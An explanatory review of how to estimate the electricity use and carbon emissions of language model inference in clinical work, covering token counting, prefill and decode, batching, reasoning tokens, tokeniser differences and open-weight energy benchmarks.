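# Energy and carbon footprint of language model inference in clinical use, and token counts as a proxy for unmeasured power

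## Why a closed model's power cannot be metered, and how tokens use energy

Every answer from a language model uses electricity, both in the chips that run the model and in the servers and cooling around them. Hospitals and clinical researchers increasingly want to know how much electricity their use of these models takes and how much greenhouse gas it emits. Many of the models they use are closed, meaning that the provider keeps the weights (the billions of numbers set by training) private and runs the model only on servers it controls or licenses, so outsiders cannot meter the power. The usual workaround is to count tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and multiply the count by an energy per token taken from another measurement.

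Suppose a radiologist sends a CT report to a closed model and asks for a structured summary. The radiologist can see the summary, the number of tokens billed, the delay and the price, but not the chip that did the work, the other requests that shared it or the power it drew. Even the make of chip is uncertain. Anthropic (2026), for example, runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), and assigns work to whichever suits it. *The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) gives this kind of remote access as the reason energy figures for the leading models are approximations.

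By contrast, a hospital can measure the energy an open-weight model uses on its own workstation, because anyone can download the weights and the workstation's graphics card has a power sensor. A short script reads the sensor many times a second while the model answers, and adding up the power over time gives the energy used for that answer. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, used onboard sensors to meter 86 models on hardware ranging from a desktop graphics card to an eight-GPU server, but could not include closed models.

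### What happens between the prompt and the answer

Software first cuts the radiologist's text into tokens. A short common word is often one token, while a drug name may take several. The tokens sent to the model are input tokens, and the tokens it generates are output tokens. Many recent models also generate reasoning tokens before the final answer. The user often doesn't see these, but the chip produces each one like any other output token.

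The server handles the request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the whole input. All the input tokens are known from the start, so the chip can work on them in parallel, and each weight it fetches from memory serves many tokens at once. The limit is mostly how fast the chip can do arithmetic. (Very short prompts are an exception: as *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) notes, they give the chip too little arithmetic per byte fetched, and memory sets the pace.)

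Prefill also fills the key-value cache. At every layer of the model, each token gets two lists of numbers, its key and its value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The server stores them in the cache to avoid computing them again. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) calculates the cache's size for OPT, an older model with 13 billion parameters: 2 lists × 5,120 numbers × 40 layers × 2 bytes comes to about 800 KB per token. A sequence of 2,048 tokens therefore takes up 1.6 GB. Many newer designs store less per token, but people also give them far longer documents.

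Decode, the second phase, generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. For each output token, the chip has to read the weights again, along with the stored keys and values of all the tokens so far. With 13 billion weights at two bytes each, the chip moves 26 GB of weights to produce one token, which may be only part of a word. It does little arithmetic on each byte, so it spends most of decode waiting for data from memory.

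Prefill therefore draws high power for a short time, and decode draws less power for much longer. An output token uses far more energy than an input token, though the exact ratio is hard to determine. Ruf and Detyniecki ran two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on an NVIDIA A100, one request at a time. With standard software, an output token used roughly 150 to 230 times the energy of an input token. With vLLM, a faster serving program, they report a ratio of 750 to 850.

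The higher figure looks doubtful. In one of the runs behind it, the 8-billion-parameter model processed about 112,000 input tokens in 3.54 seconds. At two operations per weight per token, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations, before counting attention (the step that compares tokens with one another). An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at that precision, so the job should have taken nearly six seconds. The server may have reused stored results from the warm-up run. The lower ratio is safer to use, though it also comes from a chip serving a single user, which uses the most energy per output token.

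The ratio matters in medicine because clinical inputs are long. Suppose a model receives a 20,000-token patient record and returns a 200-token summary. If an output token uses 200 times as much energy as an input token, processing the record takes as much energy as generating 100 output tokens, a third of the total. Ruf and Detyniecki point out that common estimation methods count only output tokens. This omission is small for a chat but significant for chart review.

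### Sharing the weights between requests

A provider's server usually processes many requests together in a batch. At each decode step, it reads the model's weights once and generates one token for every request in the batch, so the energy used to read the weights is shared among them. Each request has its own key-value cache, so the energy used to read that cache is not shared.

Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, put this into a short formula:

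bytes read per output token = W / B + K × L

Here W is the size of the weights in bytes, B the number of requests in the batch, K the bytes of cache per stored token, and L the number of tokens stored so far. On three small models, the sum came within 0.2%, on average, of the memory reads measured by hardware counters.

An invented example shows how the formula affects energy. The weights take up 20 GB, each stored token adds 200 KB of cache, and the chip has 80 GB of memory. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) puts the energy of moving data on an NVIDIA H100 at 11.68 picojoules per bit, or about 0.093 joules per gigabyte.

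| Tokens stored per request | Requests in batch | Weights read per output token | Cache read per output token | Energy of memory reads per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 20 GB | 1 GB | 1.96 J |
| 5,000 | 20 | 1 GB | 1 GB | 0.19 J |
| 5,000 | 60 | 0.33 GB | 1 GB | 0.12 J |
| 50,000 | 1 | 20 GB | 10 GB | 2.80 J |
| 50,000 | 6 | 3.33 GB | 10 GB | 1.25 J |

Every row uses the same model and chip. With 5,000 tokens stored, producing a token on the nearly idle server takes sixteen times as much energy as on the full one.

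On a full server, going from 5,000 stored tokens per request to 50,000 makes each output token use ten times as much energy, for two reasons. The server must read ten times as much cache for each token, and the larger caches fill the memory, so only 6 requests fit where 60 did and each accounts for a larger share of the energy used to read the weights. Energy per token also rises within a single long answer, because each token the model generates is added to the cache. When Yang and Armour let four reasoning models write at great length, the last stretch of output used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy per token as the first.

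Memory reads account for only part of the energy used, so real ratios differ from those in the table. Each token needs the same arithmetic however large the batch, which limits the savings from batching. But a chip also draws some power whatever it is doing, which increases the savings. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the energy wasted on underused chips to this static power. They found that larger batches can cut energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5. Yang and Armour found that handling one request at a time used on average 6.6 times as much energy per token as a saturated server, with individual cases ranging from 2.9 to 18.5 times. These cases came from seven configurations on one machine, so 6.6 is not a general constant, but no one disputes that batching reduces energy per token.

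The formula also assumes a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights (the active parameters) for each token. Requests in the same batch may need different weights, which makes the sharing less complete. Providers of closed models often do not publish which design they use.

The radiologist can't work out the batch size from outside, though differences in the model's answers can show that the server's load varies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial models give varying answers to an identical prompt even with random sampling switched off. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the largest cause is batching. The server processes a request together with other users' requests, and the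 size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds up its numbers, which slightly changes the rounding.

### Units, boundaries and the chain from tokens to emissions

A joule (J) is a unit of energy, and a watt (W) is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy used at a rate of one watt for an hour, or 3,600 J, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh) is 1,000 Wh. A chip that draws 300 W for ten seconds uses 3,000 J, or 0.83 Wh.

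People easily confuse power with energy, but a server that draws less power can use more energy per token. Energy per token is power divided by the throughput of the whole server, not by the speed at which one user's answer appears. In Yang and Armour's comparison, the machine that served one request at a time drew 1.5 times less power than the saturated one but produced 11 times fewer tokens per second, so it used about seven times as much energy per token. One joule per token equals 0.28 Wh per thousand tokens.

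The system boundary of an estimate is the list of what it includes. The narrowest common boundary includes only the chip. Wider ones add the server's ordinary processors, memory and fans, then machines kept idle in case demand rises, then cooling and power delivery, and finally hardware manufacturing. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPUs typically account for over 60% of the energy used by the machines tested, so a chip-only estimate omits a substantial share.

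The choice of measurement boundary can even reverse a comparison, which matters to a hospital choosing hardware by energy use. Yang and Armour ran the same models on a small desktop machine, the GB10, and on a workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000. The GB10 used 0.61 times as much energy as the card according to its GPU reading, but that reading excluded the GB10's memory, while the card's reading included its own. When they counted the GB10's whole chip package, the ratio rose to 1.03.

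Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. With a PUE of 1.2, each kilowatt-hour used by the computing equipment requires another 0.2 kWh for cooling, power conversion and other building overheads. The common practice of multiplying a chip's energy by PUE understates the total energy of serving a model, because it adds only these overheads. It leaves out the server's other components and idle machines, which PUE counts as computing equipment. In Google's production figures, as Yang and Armour summarise them, the total is about 1.7 times the energy of the active chips once host machines, idle capacity and building overheads are included.

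Multiplying electricity use by carbon intensity gives emissions. Carbon intensity is the mass of greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity, in grams of CO2e per kWh, where CO2e (carbon dioxide equivalent) puts different gases on one scale. It varies with the grid and the hour, and a user of a closed model may not know which data centre processed the request.

These quantities make up the chain behind every token-based estimate:

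tokens × energy per token × overheads × carbon intensity = emissions

Input and output tokens use such different amounts of energy that the first two terms are better written as a sum: input tokens times energy per input token, plus output tokens times energy per output token. For example, ignoring the input, an answer of 1,000 output tokens at 1 J per token uses 1,000 J, or 0.28 Wh, at the chip. An overhead multiplier of 1.7 raises that to 0.47 Wh, and a grid that emits 400 g of CO2e per kWh brings the emissions to 0.19 g of CO2e. All of these numbers are invented except the 1.7. In practice, the radiologist would know the token count from the bill but would have to borrow the other figures. Because the terms are multiplied, a borrowed figure that is five times too high makes the estimate five times too high.

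### What a single energy-per-token factor assumes

Multiplying a token count by a single factor to estimate energy use assumes that energy rises in proportion to tokens (linearity), that the factor comes from a serving set-up like the one that handled the query, and that we know what the factor includes (its system boundary).

Linearity holds up fairly well, with a catch. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports an almost perfectly straight line between output tokens and total energy (R² above 0.99). But a straight line need not pass through zero. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, split the energy of a request into a fixed part, which covers prefill and setup, and a part that grows with each output token:

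energy = fixed part + output tokens × energy per generation step

In one of their tests, a small model answered 16 requests at once, each with about 4,000 tokens of context. When the answers grew from 10 tokens to 512, the batch's total energy rose from 1.19 to 5.93 kJ, while the average per output token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 J. Those two points imply a fixed 68 J or so per request, plus about 0.6 J per output token. Applying the per-token average from the short answers to the long ones would overestimate their energy tenfold. The opposite mistake is easier to make in a clinic, where a model may read pages of notes and reply with a single diagnosis code. A per-token average taken from long answers would then miss nearly all the energy.

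In the same test, the fixed part of the energy, spread over the 4,000 tokens of context, implies that an output token uses about 35 times as much energy as an input token. Ruf and Detyniecki measured a ratio of 150 or more. The model and the chip were different, so the two ratios are not strictly comparable, but batching should narrow the gap because it reduces the energy per output token and does little for input tokens, which keep the chip busy anyway. On a provider's busy servers, long clinical inputs therefore probably account for a larger share of energy use than single-user tests suggest. For very long outputs, energy use also stops rising linearly with output length, as Vellaisamy and colleagues acknowledge, because the growing cache increases the energy needed for each further step.

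The serving set-up is the weakest point in an energy estimate for a closed model. Vartziotis and colleagues define energy per input token and per output token as each phase's energy divided by its tokens, and they note that neither is a fixed property of a model. Both change with the hardware, the numerical precision of the weights, the batch, the lengths of prompt and answer, and any reuse of the cache. Applying measurements of an open-weight model on a workstation, taken one request at a time, to a provider's busy servers will probably overestimate energy use, perhaps several times over. Figures from saturated servers may underestimate energy use at lighter loads, and Yang and Armour warn against applying theirs in that case.

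The boundary is easier to get right, provided the source of the factor states it. Some figures divide a whole facility's power budget by the tokens it produces, while others come from sensors on the chips. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* warns that the two are not interchangeable. A chip-only factor, such as the one Vartziotis and colleagues calculate, needs overheads added for the rest of the server, idle machines and the building. A facility-wide factor already includes cooling, so multiplying it by PUE would count the cooling twice.

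## Counting the tokens of a clinical request

Of the terms needed to estimate emissions from tokens, a hospital can get only the token count from its own records. Counting takes some care because the text a clinician types and reads is often a small part of what the model processes.

Suppose hospital software sends the radiologist's CT report to the model through an application programming interface (API), the channel for requests to a provider's servers. The input includes the report and, before it, system instructions that set the model's role and the format of the answer. It may also include older notes from the patient's record, passages retrieved from a guideline, and definitions of tools the model can call, such as a laboratory lookup.

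Additions that look small can take many tokens. In the examples from Anthropic's *Token counting*, a four-word instruction and a greeting come to 14 tokens, but a one-line question about the weather comes to 403 when the request includes the definition of one weather tool. A picture with the words "Describe this image" comes to 1,028 tokens, and a PDF with a one-line request comes to 2,188. At that rate, four scans would add about 4,000 tokens to a clinical question.

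### Reasoning tokens and cached input

After each call, the API returns a usage record with the token counts. The example record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens. The visible answer is about 162 tokens, so an estimate based on it would miss 86% of the output. OpenAI says a simple problem may take a few hundred reasoning tokens and a complex one tens of thousands. If a request reaches its token limit while the model is still reasoning, the hospital pays for the tokens and the chip uses energy, but no answer comes back.

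Anthropic also bills reasoning as output. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, its newer models return no reasoning text by default, and users cannot switch reasoning off on several of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Users who ask to see the reasoning get a summary written by a different model. Anthropic charges for the original reasoning, not the summary, so the billed count leaves out the work of summarising. On most recent Claude models, reasoning from earlier turns stays in the conversation and counts as input in later turns.

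Google's *Count tokens for Gemini models* lists separate fields for the prompt, the output and the "thoughts", and the output field excludes the thoughts. Adding input to output therefore undercounts the total for Gemini, though it gives the full total for an OpenAI model. Some software drops the thoughts field. A developer's forum post, *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, shows a record with 15 prompt tokens, 18 output tokens and a total of 175. The other 142 are presumably reasoning tokens, nearly eight times as many as in the visible answer.

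Cached input also needs to be counted separately. If a request begins with the same text as a recent one, such as a hospital's standing instructions, the provider can reuse the stored keys and values and skip most of the prefill for that text. An answer on OpenAI's forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, works through a request with 500 new input tokens, 2,000 cached ones, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token reply. OpenAI's record would show 2,500 input tokens, with the cached part itemised, and about 3,300 output tokens. The 2,000 cached tokens take less energy than new input because the chip doesn't process them again, but they still take some because it reads their keys and values from memory for every token it generates.

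A clinician who uses a chat window instead of an API usually gets no counts at all.

| Part of the request | In an API's usage record | In a chat window |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions and tool definitions | Within input | Hidden |
| Clinical record and retrieved documents | Within input | Pasted text visible, retrieved text often hidden |
| Images | Within input | Picture visible, token count hidden |
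| Visible answer | Within output | Text visible, token count hidden |
| Reasoning | Within output (OpenAI, Anthropic) or a separate field (Google) | Hidden, or shown as a summary |
| Cached input | Itemised separately | Hidden |
| Retries and agent steps | One record per call, which the user must add up | Mostly hidden |

The visible text of a chat therefore gives only a minimum token count, which for a reasoning model may be a small fraction of the true count.

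### Why companies' counts differ

A tokeniser splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary of pieces. Each company builds its own, so a drug name that is one token in one vocabulary may be four in another. Counts can also change between one company's models. When Anthropic introduced a new tokeniser with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said the same input could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, based on traffic through OpenRouter's own service, puts the increase at 32 to 34% for prompts above 10,000 tokens and 42 to 45% for smaller ones. OpenRouter compared different prompts before and after the change, so Anthropic's range is the better guide for a given text.

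The gap can be wider between companies. The software company Playcode ran identical files of computer code through Anthropic's and OpenAI's tokenisers, and Anthropic's produced 1.36 to 1.73 times as many tokens. The difference could be larger or smaller for clinical text, with its abbreviations and laboratory values. A hospital can count the tokens in its own notes with Anthropic's free counting service, and Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, offers a tool that counts the same text for several Claude models.

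The extra tokens require extra computation, because a server takes 30% more decode steps when the tokeniser splits the same answer into 30% more pieces. Errors arise when someone counts tokens with one company's tokeniser and applies the count to another company's model, or ranks models by energy per token. A model that uses 10% less energy per token but needs 30% more tokens for the same summary uses 17% more energy in total.

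### Repeated answers to ultrasound cases

In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) recorded both tokens and time for closed models on a clinical task. They gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society, typically with four images each, and ran every case 20 times. GPT-4o answered without a reasoning phase. The researchers turned on extended reasoning for the other three, at the "high" setting where the model had one.

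| Model | Mean tokens, one run | Mean seconds, one run | Mean tokens, 20 runs | Mean seconds, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4,353 | 6.4 | 86,877 | 118 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 5,551 | 29.5 | 110,344 | 750 |
| GPT-5 | 6,348 | 70.7 | 127,879 | 1,768 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8,774 | 54.8 | 178,114 | 1,104 |

Gemini 3 Pro used the most tokens, 38% more than GPT-5, but GPT-5 took the most time. Han and colleagues describe GPT-5 as having the highest resource consumption, which is true only of time. The size of the gaps between models also depends on the measure. GPT-5 used 1.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o but took 11 times as long.

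How to interpret the totals depends heavily on whether they include reasoning tokens, which the article doesn't specify. It defines output tokens only as the "model-generated response". OpenAI and Anthropic count reasoning as output, so totals taken from their usage records would include it. For Gemini, it depends on whether the researchers used Google's total or added the input and output fields.

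The spread of the counts gives some evidence of what the totals include. A model received the same images and text in all 20 runs of a case, so its input count was the same in every run. If the totals included only that input and a short answer, averaging over 20 runs would barely change the standard deviation across cases. For GPT-4o it barely changes, from 1,402 tokens for a single run to 1,393 for the average of 20. But it falls from 2,026 to 1,761 for GPT-5 and from 2,993 to 2,716 for Gemini, which suggests that both totals include something that varies a lot between runs, most likely reasoning. For Claude the fall, from 1,477 to 1,443, is too small to be strong evidence either way.

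If the totals include reasoning tokens, that explains why GPT-5 took so much longer for so few extra tokens. Suppose GPT-4o's 4,353 tokens were 4,303 of input and 50 of output, and GPT-5's were the same plus 1,995 reasoning tokens. Suppose also that an output token uses 35 times as much energy as an input token, the ratio implied by the batched test described earlier. GPT-4o's run would then use as much energy as about 6,000 input tokens, and GPT-5's as much as about 76,000. GPT-5 would use about 12.5 times as much energy with only about 1.5 times as many total tokens. The split is invented, and the calculation assumes that both models use the same energy per token, which nobody outside OpenAI can check, but the example shows that a combined total is a poor guide to energy use. Studies should report input, cached input, visible output and reasoning tokens separately so that readers can estimate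 energy.

Time is also an imperfect proxy for energy use. When the number of runs doubled from 10 to 20, Claude's token count doubled too, but its mean time rose from 288 seconds to 750. Two of Claude's 1,880 calls and five of GPT-5's took more than 500 seconds each, and Han and colleagues suspect delays or timeouts in the API. An estimate based on time would count that waiting as energy use, even though the chip may have been processing another user's request.

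Running each case 20 times used almost exactly 20 times the tokens of a single run. Taking the majority answer significantly improved accuracy only for Claude, from 49% to 55%, and Claude had reached that level by the tenth run. The runs were repeated to judge how far to trust an answer, and about ten were enough for that too. Energy use may rise less than twentyfold, because a provider could cache the images and text that every run of a case shares.

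### Agents that take several steps

An agent is a model that works through a task in a series of calls, using tools and reading the results. Each call normally sends the whole conversation again. Suppose an agent starts with 3,000 tokens of instructions and notes, and each step adds 500 tokens of tool results and replies. The tenth call has an input of 7,500 tokens, but the ten calls together send 52,500. With perfect caching, the server would process only 7,500 of those as new text and reuse stored results for the other 45,000. The total input count is therefore seven times the amount of new text, and an estimate that treats all of it as new would greatly overstate the energy of prefill.

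Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, measured how many extra tokens it takes to repeat such sessions. Their agent, which runs on a hospital's own machines, questions a simulated patient, requests examinations and test results, and gives a diagnosis within ten turns. Running every case five times used about five times as many agent tokens as running it once. They counted the simulated patient's tokens separately, which is useful because a real clinic would not run a simulator.

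The repeats helped more here than in the ultrasound study. The agent was right in about 90% of the 551 cases in the main test, and in 98.9% of the 272 cases where its five diagnoses agreed closely. A hospital might therefore let it handle such cases alone and send the rest to a doctor. Each case handled alone would then take as many tokens as about ten sessions, because the agent also runs five times on every case sent to a doctor. Adding a second model to criticise the diagnosis used more tokens and didn't improve overall accuracy (87.1%, against 88.4% without it).

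### Does a shorter prompt save energy?

In November 2024, the University of Reading's *Limit hospital emissions by using short AI prompts* (2024) publicised a study led by Oliver Kleinig of the University of Adelaide. The study proposes five questions for healthcare providers: whether they need a language model at all, which one to choose, how to optimise it, what hardware to run it on and what data to share. The headline advice, to use smaller, more specific prompts, comes under optimisation.

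In the same release, Kleinig says that one AI query uses enough electricity to charge a smartphone 11 times, which would be well over 100 Wh. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (Johnson, 2026) cites Google's median of 0.24 Wh per text prompt. This is hundreds of times less, so the smartphone figure is not useful for estimating ordinary queries.

The advice itself makes sense for long records. In the earlier example of a 20,000-token record and a 200-token summary, halving the record would save about 17% of the energy if an output token uses 200 times as much as an input token, and about 37% if it uses 35 times as much. Both figures assume the summary stays the same length.

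Johnson's experiment casts doubt on that assumption. Johnson used software to shorten prompts to 70%, 50% or 30% of their tokens, then sent them to three closed or remotely hosted models through their APIs. Of 28,428 planned calls, 28,421 succeeded. The detailed results cover 16,270 of these calls and compare GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-Chat on programming, mathematics and general knowledge questions, none of which were clinical.

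| Share of prompt kept | Answers that passed, both models | Change in estimated energy, DeepSeek-Chat | Change in estimated energy, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26.0% | – | – |
| 70% | 1.5% | +257% | +2.4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | +753% | −26% |
| 30% | 0.2% | +2,140% | +22% |

DeepSeek-Chat's average answer grew from 21 tokens with the full prompt to 798 with the shortest, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed between 20 and 39. Johnson does not settle on a cause. One possibility is that compression removed the words that told the model to answer briefly.

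The energy columns add no independent evidence, because Johnson calculated them from token counts with a formula and never measured the models' power use. The 2,140% figure mostly reflects the longer output, converted to joules. The absolute values also look wrong. A GPT-4o-mini call is listed at 0.0066 J for about 20 output tokens, which is hundreds of times less than the memory reads alone would use on the full server in the earlier example.

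The collapse in quality, or at least its size, is also open to doubt. A pass rate of 26% with the full prompt is low for a set that includes grade-school arithmetic, and answers of about 20 tokens leave little room for a working program. Johnson also found that quality fell by about 27% over the course of the experiment, perhaps because the APIs changed. Johnson had earlier found that programming prompts could lose 40% of their tokens without losing quality, so something in this set-up may have made the models unusually sensitive to compression.

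The growth in DeepSeek-Chat's output is a direct count, though, and it shows how the advice can backfire. If an output token uses 35 times as much energy as an input token, 777 extra output tokens cancel the energy saved by cutting 27,000 input tokens, which is more than the entire patient record in the example above.

Deleting words automatically also differs from leaving out irrelevant documents and keeping the instructions whole, as a careful clinician would. Johnson did not test the clinician's approach. A hospital that tries it should compare output token counts, including reasoning tokens, before and after, and check the answers. With reasoning models, it can also limit output more directly by lowering the effort setting, which both OpenAI and Anthropic say reduces the number of tokens generated.

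## What benchmarks of open-weight models have measured

To convert token counts into energy, a hospital needs a figure for energy per token, which it nearly always takes from tests of open-weight models. Those tests have produced figures from under 0.1 J to about 260 J per output token, and much of that range comes from differences in how testers ran the models.

### How researchers meter a model

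Most benchmarks read the graphics card's power sensor through NVML, NVIDIA's management library, and add up the readings over time. *Energy Measurement*, the documentation for the metering tool LLenergyMeasure, gives a polling interval of 100 milliseconds and a sensor accuracy of ±5%. Where possible, the tool instead uses Zeus, which reads a running energy counter in the card, so power between readings doesn't have to be estimated. Both methods use the same sensor, so the ±5% applies to both. CodeCarbon, a package for estimating the emissions of computing, samples less often.

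Infrequent power readings affect energy figures most when answers are short. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026) tested 18 small models on a consumer graphics card and read the card's power twice a second. The fastest model took about 1.6 seconds per answer on average, so its typical energy figure is based on about three readings, and its reply to "What is the capital of France?" may have had only one. Averaging over 45 answers per model reduces some of the resulting error.

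The result also depends on whether idle power is included, as it was by Zähl and colleagues. Subtracting it would have cut the figure for their smallest model by 29%, but for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model by only 13%. Temperature also affects the result, because a hot chip draws more power than a cool one for the same computation. The length of a test and the cooling time before the next one both affect the reading, according to the ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Engineering* (2026), from a University of Michigan group that benchmarks AI energy use.

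A GPU's sensor doesn't measure the rest of the machine. Intel processors have energy counters for processor and memory, and a server's management controller or a metered power strip in the rack can measure the total. Niu and colleagues combined these sources in TokenPowerBench. People who rent cloud machines usually can't do this. In *From Prompts to Power*, Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas (2025) counted only GPU energy because Google Cloud, where they ran their tests, gave them no access to the processor counters. They cite an earlier study in which processor, memory and disk used about 12% of the total. On the TokenPowerBench servers, the share outside the GPUs could be as high as 40%. A hospital that uses a GPU-only figure therefore can't correct it with one standard percentage.

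The most direct method is to put a meter on every supply cable. Heidelberg University's *System-Level Power Profiling for AI Workloads at ESAIL* describes such a rig, with an adapter between the motherboard and the graphics card because the card draws part of its power through the slot, where the cable meters can't measure it.

Even a perfect meter can't isolate one request in a batch, so researchers have to divide the batch's total energy. Caravaca and colleagues gave every prompt in a batch the same input and output length, then divided the energy by the number of prompts. Chung and colleagues measured the server's energy while it was fully loaded and divided it by the number of tokens generated. Their energy per output token therefore already includes prefill, the processing of input tokens, and adding a separate estimate for input tokens would count that energy twice. TokenPowerBench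 labels each power reading as prefill or decode. This works when the two phases run at different times, but many servers process one user's input while generating another user's answer, so Caravaca and colleagues did not try to separate them.

### The main benchmarks

Early studies such as *From Words to Watts* (Samsi and colleagues, 2023) measured only the accelerator's power on a few fixed set-ups. Later ones cover far more models and conditions. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test suite and public leaderboard meant to reproduce realistic serving. Version 3.0, announced in February 2026, has newer models and reasoning tasks (The ML.ENERGY Newsletter, *Release*). *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on how common speed-ups affect energy use. The AI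 Energy Score leaderboard lists the GPU energy each model uses for 1,000 queries. All its official tests run on NVIDIA H100s, according to documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

| Benchmark | Models | Hardware and software | Requests | Energy counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenPowerBench (Niu and colleagues) | More than 15, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | H100 servers, four serving programs | Batches of 32 to 1,024, prompts up to 10,000 tokens | GPU, processor, memory, whole server |
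| Caravaca and colleagues | 55 models, plus about 100 altered copies | 21 GPU configurations, vLLM | Single and batched, mostly under 1,000 tokens | GPU |
| Fernandez and colleagues | 1 to 32 billion parameters | A6000, RTX 6000 Ada and A100, PyTorch and vLLM | Batches of 1 to 1,024 | GPU |
| ML.ENERGY (Chung and colleagues) | 46, including image and video models | H100 and B200, vLLM for language models | Many batch sizes, up to a full server | GPU |
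| Zähl and colleagues | 18, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | One RTX 4060 Ti, Ollama | One at a time | GPU |
| AI Energy Score | Open leaderboard | H100 | One at a time | GPU |

Caravaca and colleagues took copies of real models and changed one feature in each, such as the number of layers, to isolate its effect on energy use.

### Model size and active parameters

Larger models use more energy per token, but the size of the increase varies between benchmarks. In TokenPowerBench, energy per token was 7.3 times as high for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters as for one with 1 billion. That is far less than proportional to the 70-fold increase in parameters, although Niu and colleagues call it "super-linear". On the consumer card used by Zähl and colleagues, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters used 2.48 J per output token and one with 0.5 billion used 0.27 J, a ninefold difference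 for 14 times the parameters.

Caravaca and colleagues found a steeper rise in energy with model size. With batching, their best set-ups used 0.0075 Wh per prompt for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.0835 Wh for Llama 3 70B, which is 11 times the energy for about 9 times the parameters. Their table doesn't give prompt lengths, but its figure for a single request to Llama 3.1 405B matches one they report elsewhere for 300 input and 300 output tokens. If those token counts apply to the whole table, the 8B and 70B models used about 0.09 J and 1.0 J per output token.

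Differences in hardware probably explain much of the disagreement. Niu and colleagues ran their comparison on servers with four H100s. A 1-billion-parameter model uses little of that capacity, so it appears less efficient than it would on a smaller server. Caravaca and colleagues chose the best set-up for each model, with one H100 for the 8B model and four for the 70B.

Parameter count is a weak guide to energy use, even among models of similar size. On its own, it explained about half the variation in energy use in Caravaca and colleagues' data (R² of 0.49). OPT-2.7B used more than twice as much energy as Gemma 2B on the same card, although the two have nearly the same number of parameters. OPT-2.7B has 32 layers and Gemma 2B has 18, and each token passes through them in sequence.

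Mixture-of-experts models are harder to compare because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Chung and colleagues tested a Qwen 3 model that has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. It used 3.6 times less energy per token than the dense 32-billion model, a much smaller saving than the elevenfold drop in active parameters would suggest. A larger Qwen 3 model, with 235 billion parameters and 22 billion active, used more energy than the dense 32-billion model because its weights need more GPUs. Fernandez and colleagues found that a mixture-of-experts model used up to 54% more energy than a dense model with about the same number of active parameters, which they attribute to slower code for the expert layers.

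Published figures for Mixtral 8x7B conflict. Niu and colleagues put its energy per token close to that of a dense 8-billion-parameter model, while Caravaca and colleagues report 0.0485 Wh per prompt, more than six times their figure for Llama 3.1 8B. The second test used older A100 chips, but one chip generation alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold gap.

A factor for one model therefore can't simply be scaled up or down to fit another, even when both sizes are public.

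### Input length, output length and images

Caravaca and colleagues compared the energy use of three prompts on an A100 GPU, averaged over all the models they ran on it. The baseline had 100 input and 100 output tokens. Raising the input to 900 tokens multiplied the energy by 2.19, and raising the output to 900 instead multiplied it by 11.

The 800 extra output tokens added 8.4 times as much energy as the 800 extra input tokens. This ratio is far below the roughly 35 implied by the small batched test described earlier and the 150 or more that Ruf and Detyniecki measured for a single user. The energy values are low enough that the prompts must have run in batches, so the result fits the expectation that batching narrows the gap in energy between output and input tokens. At a ratio of 8.4, reading a 20,000-token record would take over 90% of the energy used to summarize it in 200 tokens, though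 this extrapolates well beyond the lengths tested.

The elevenfold rise is also inconsistent with a constant energy per output token. At a constant rate, nine times the output would use at most nine times the energy, and less if the input used any. The growing key-value cache is the likely reason for the excess.

In TokenPowerBench, energy per token for Llama 3 70B roughly tripled when prompts grew from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. Niu and colleagues attribute this to prefill and say that each new output token still takes the same amount of computation. They must be largely right about prefill, because their measure spreads its energy over the tokens, but they overlook the larger cache that each output token has to read.

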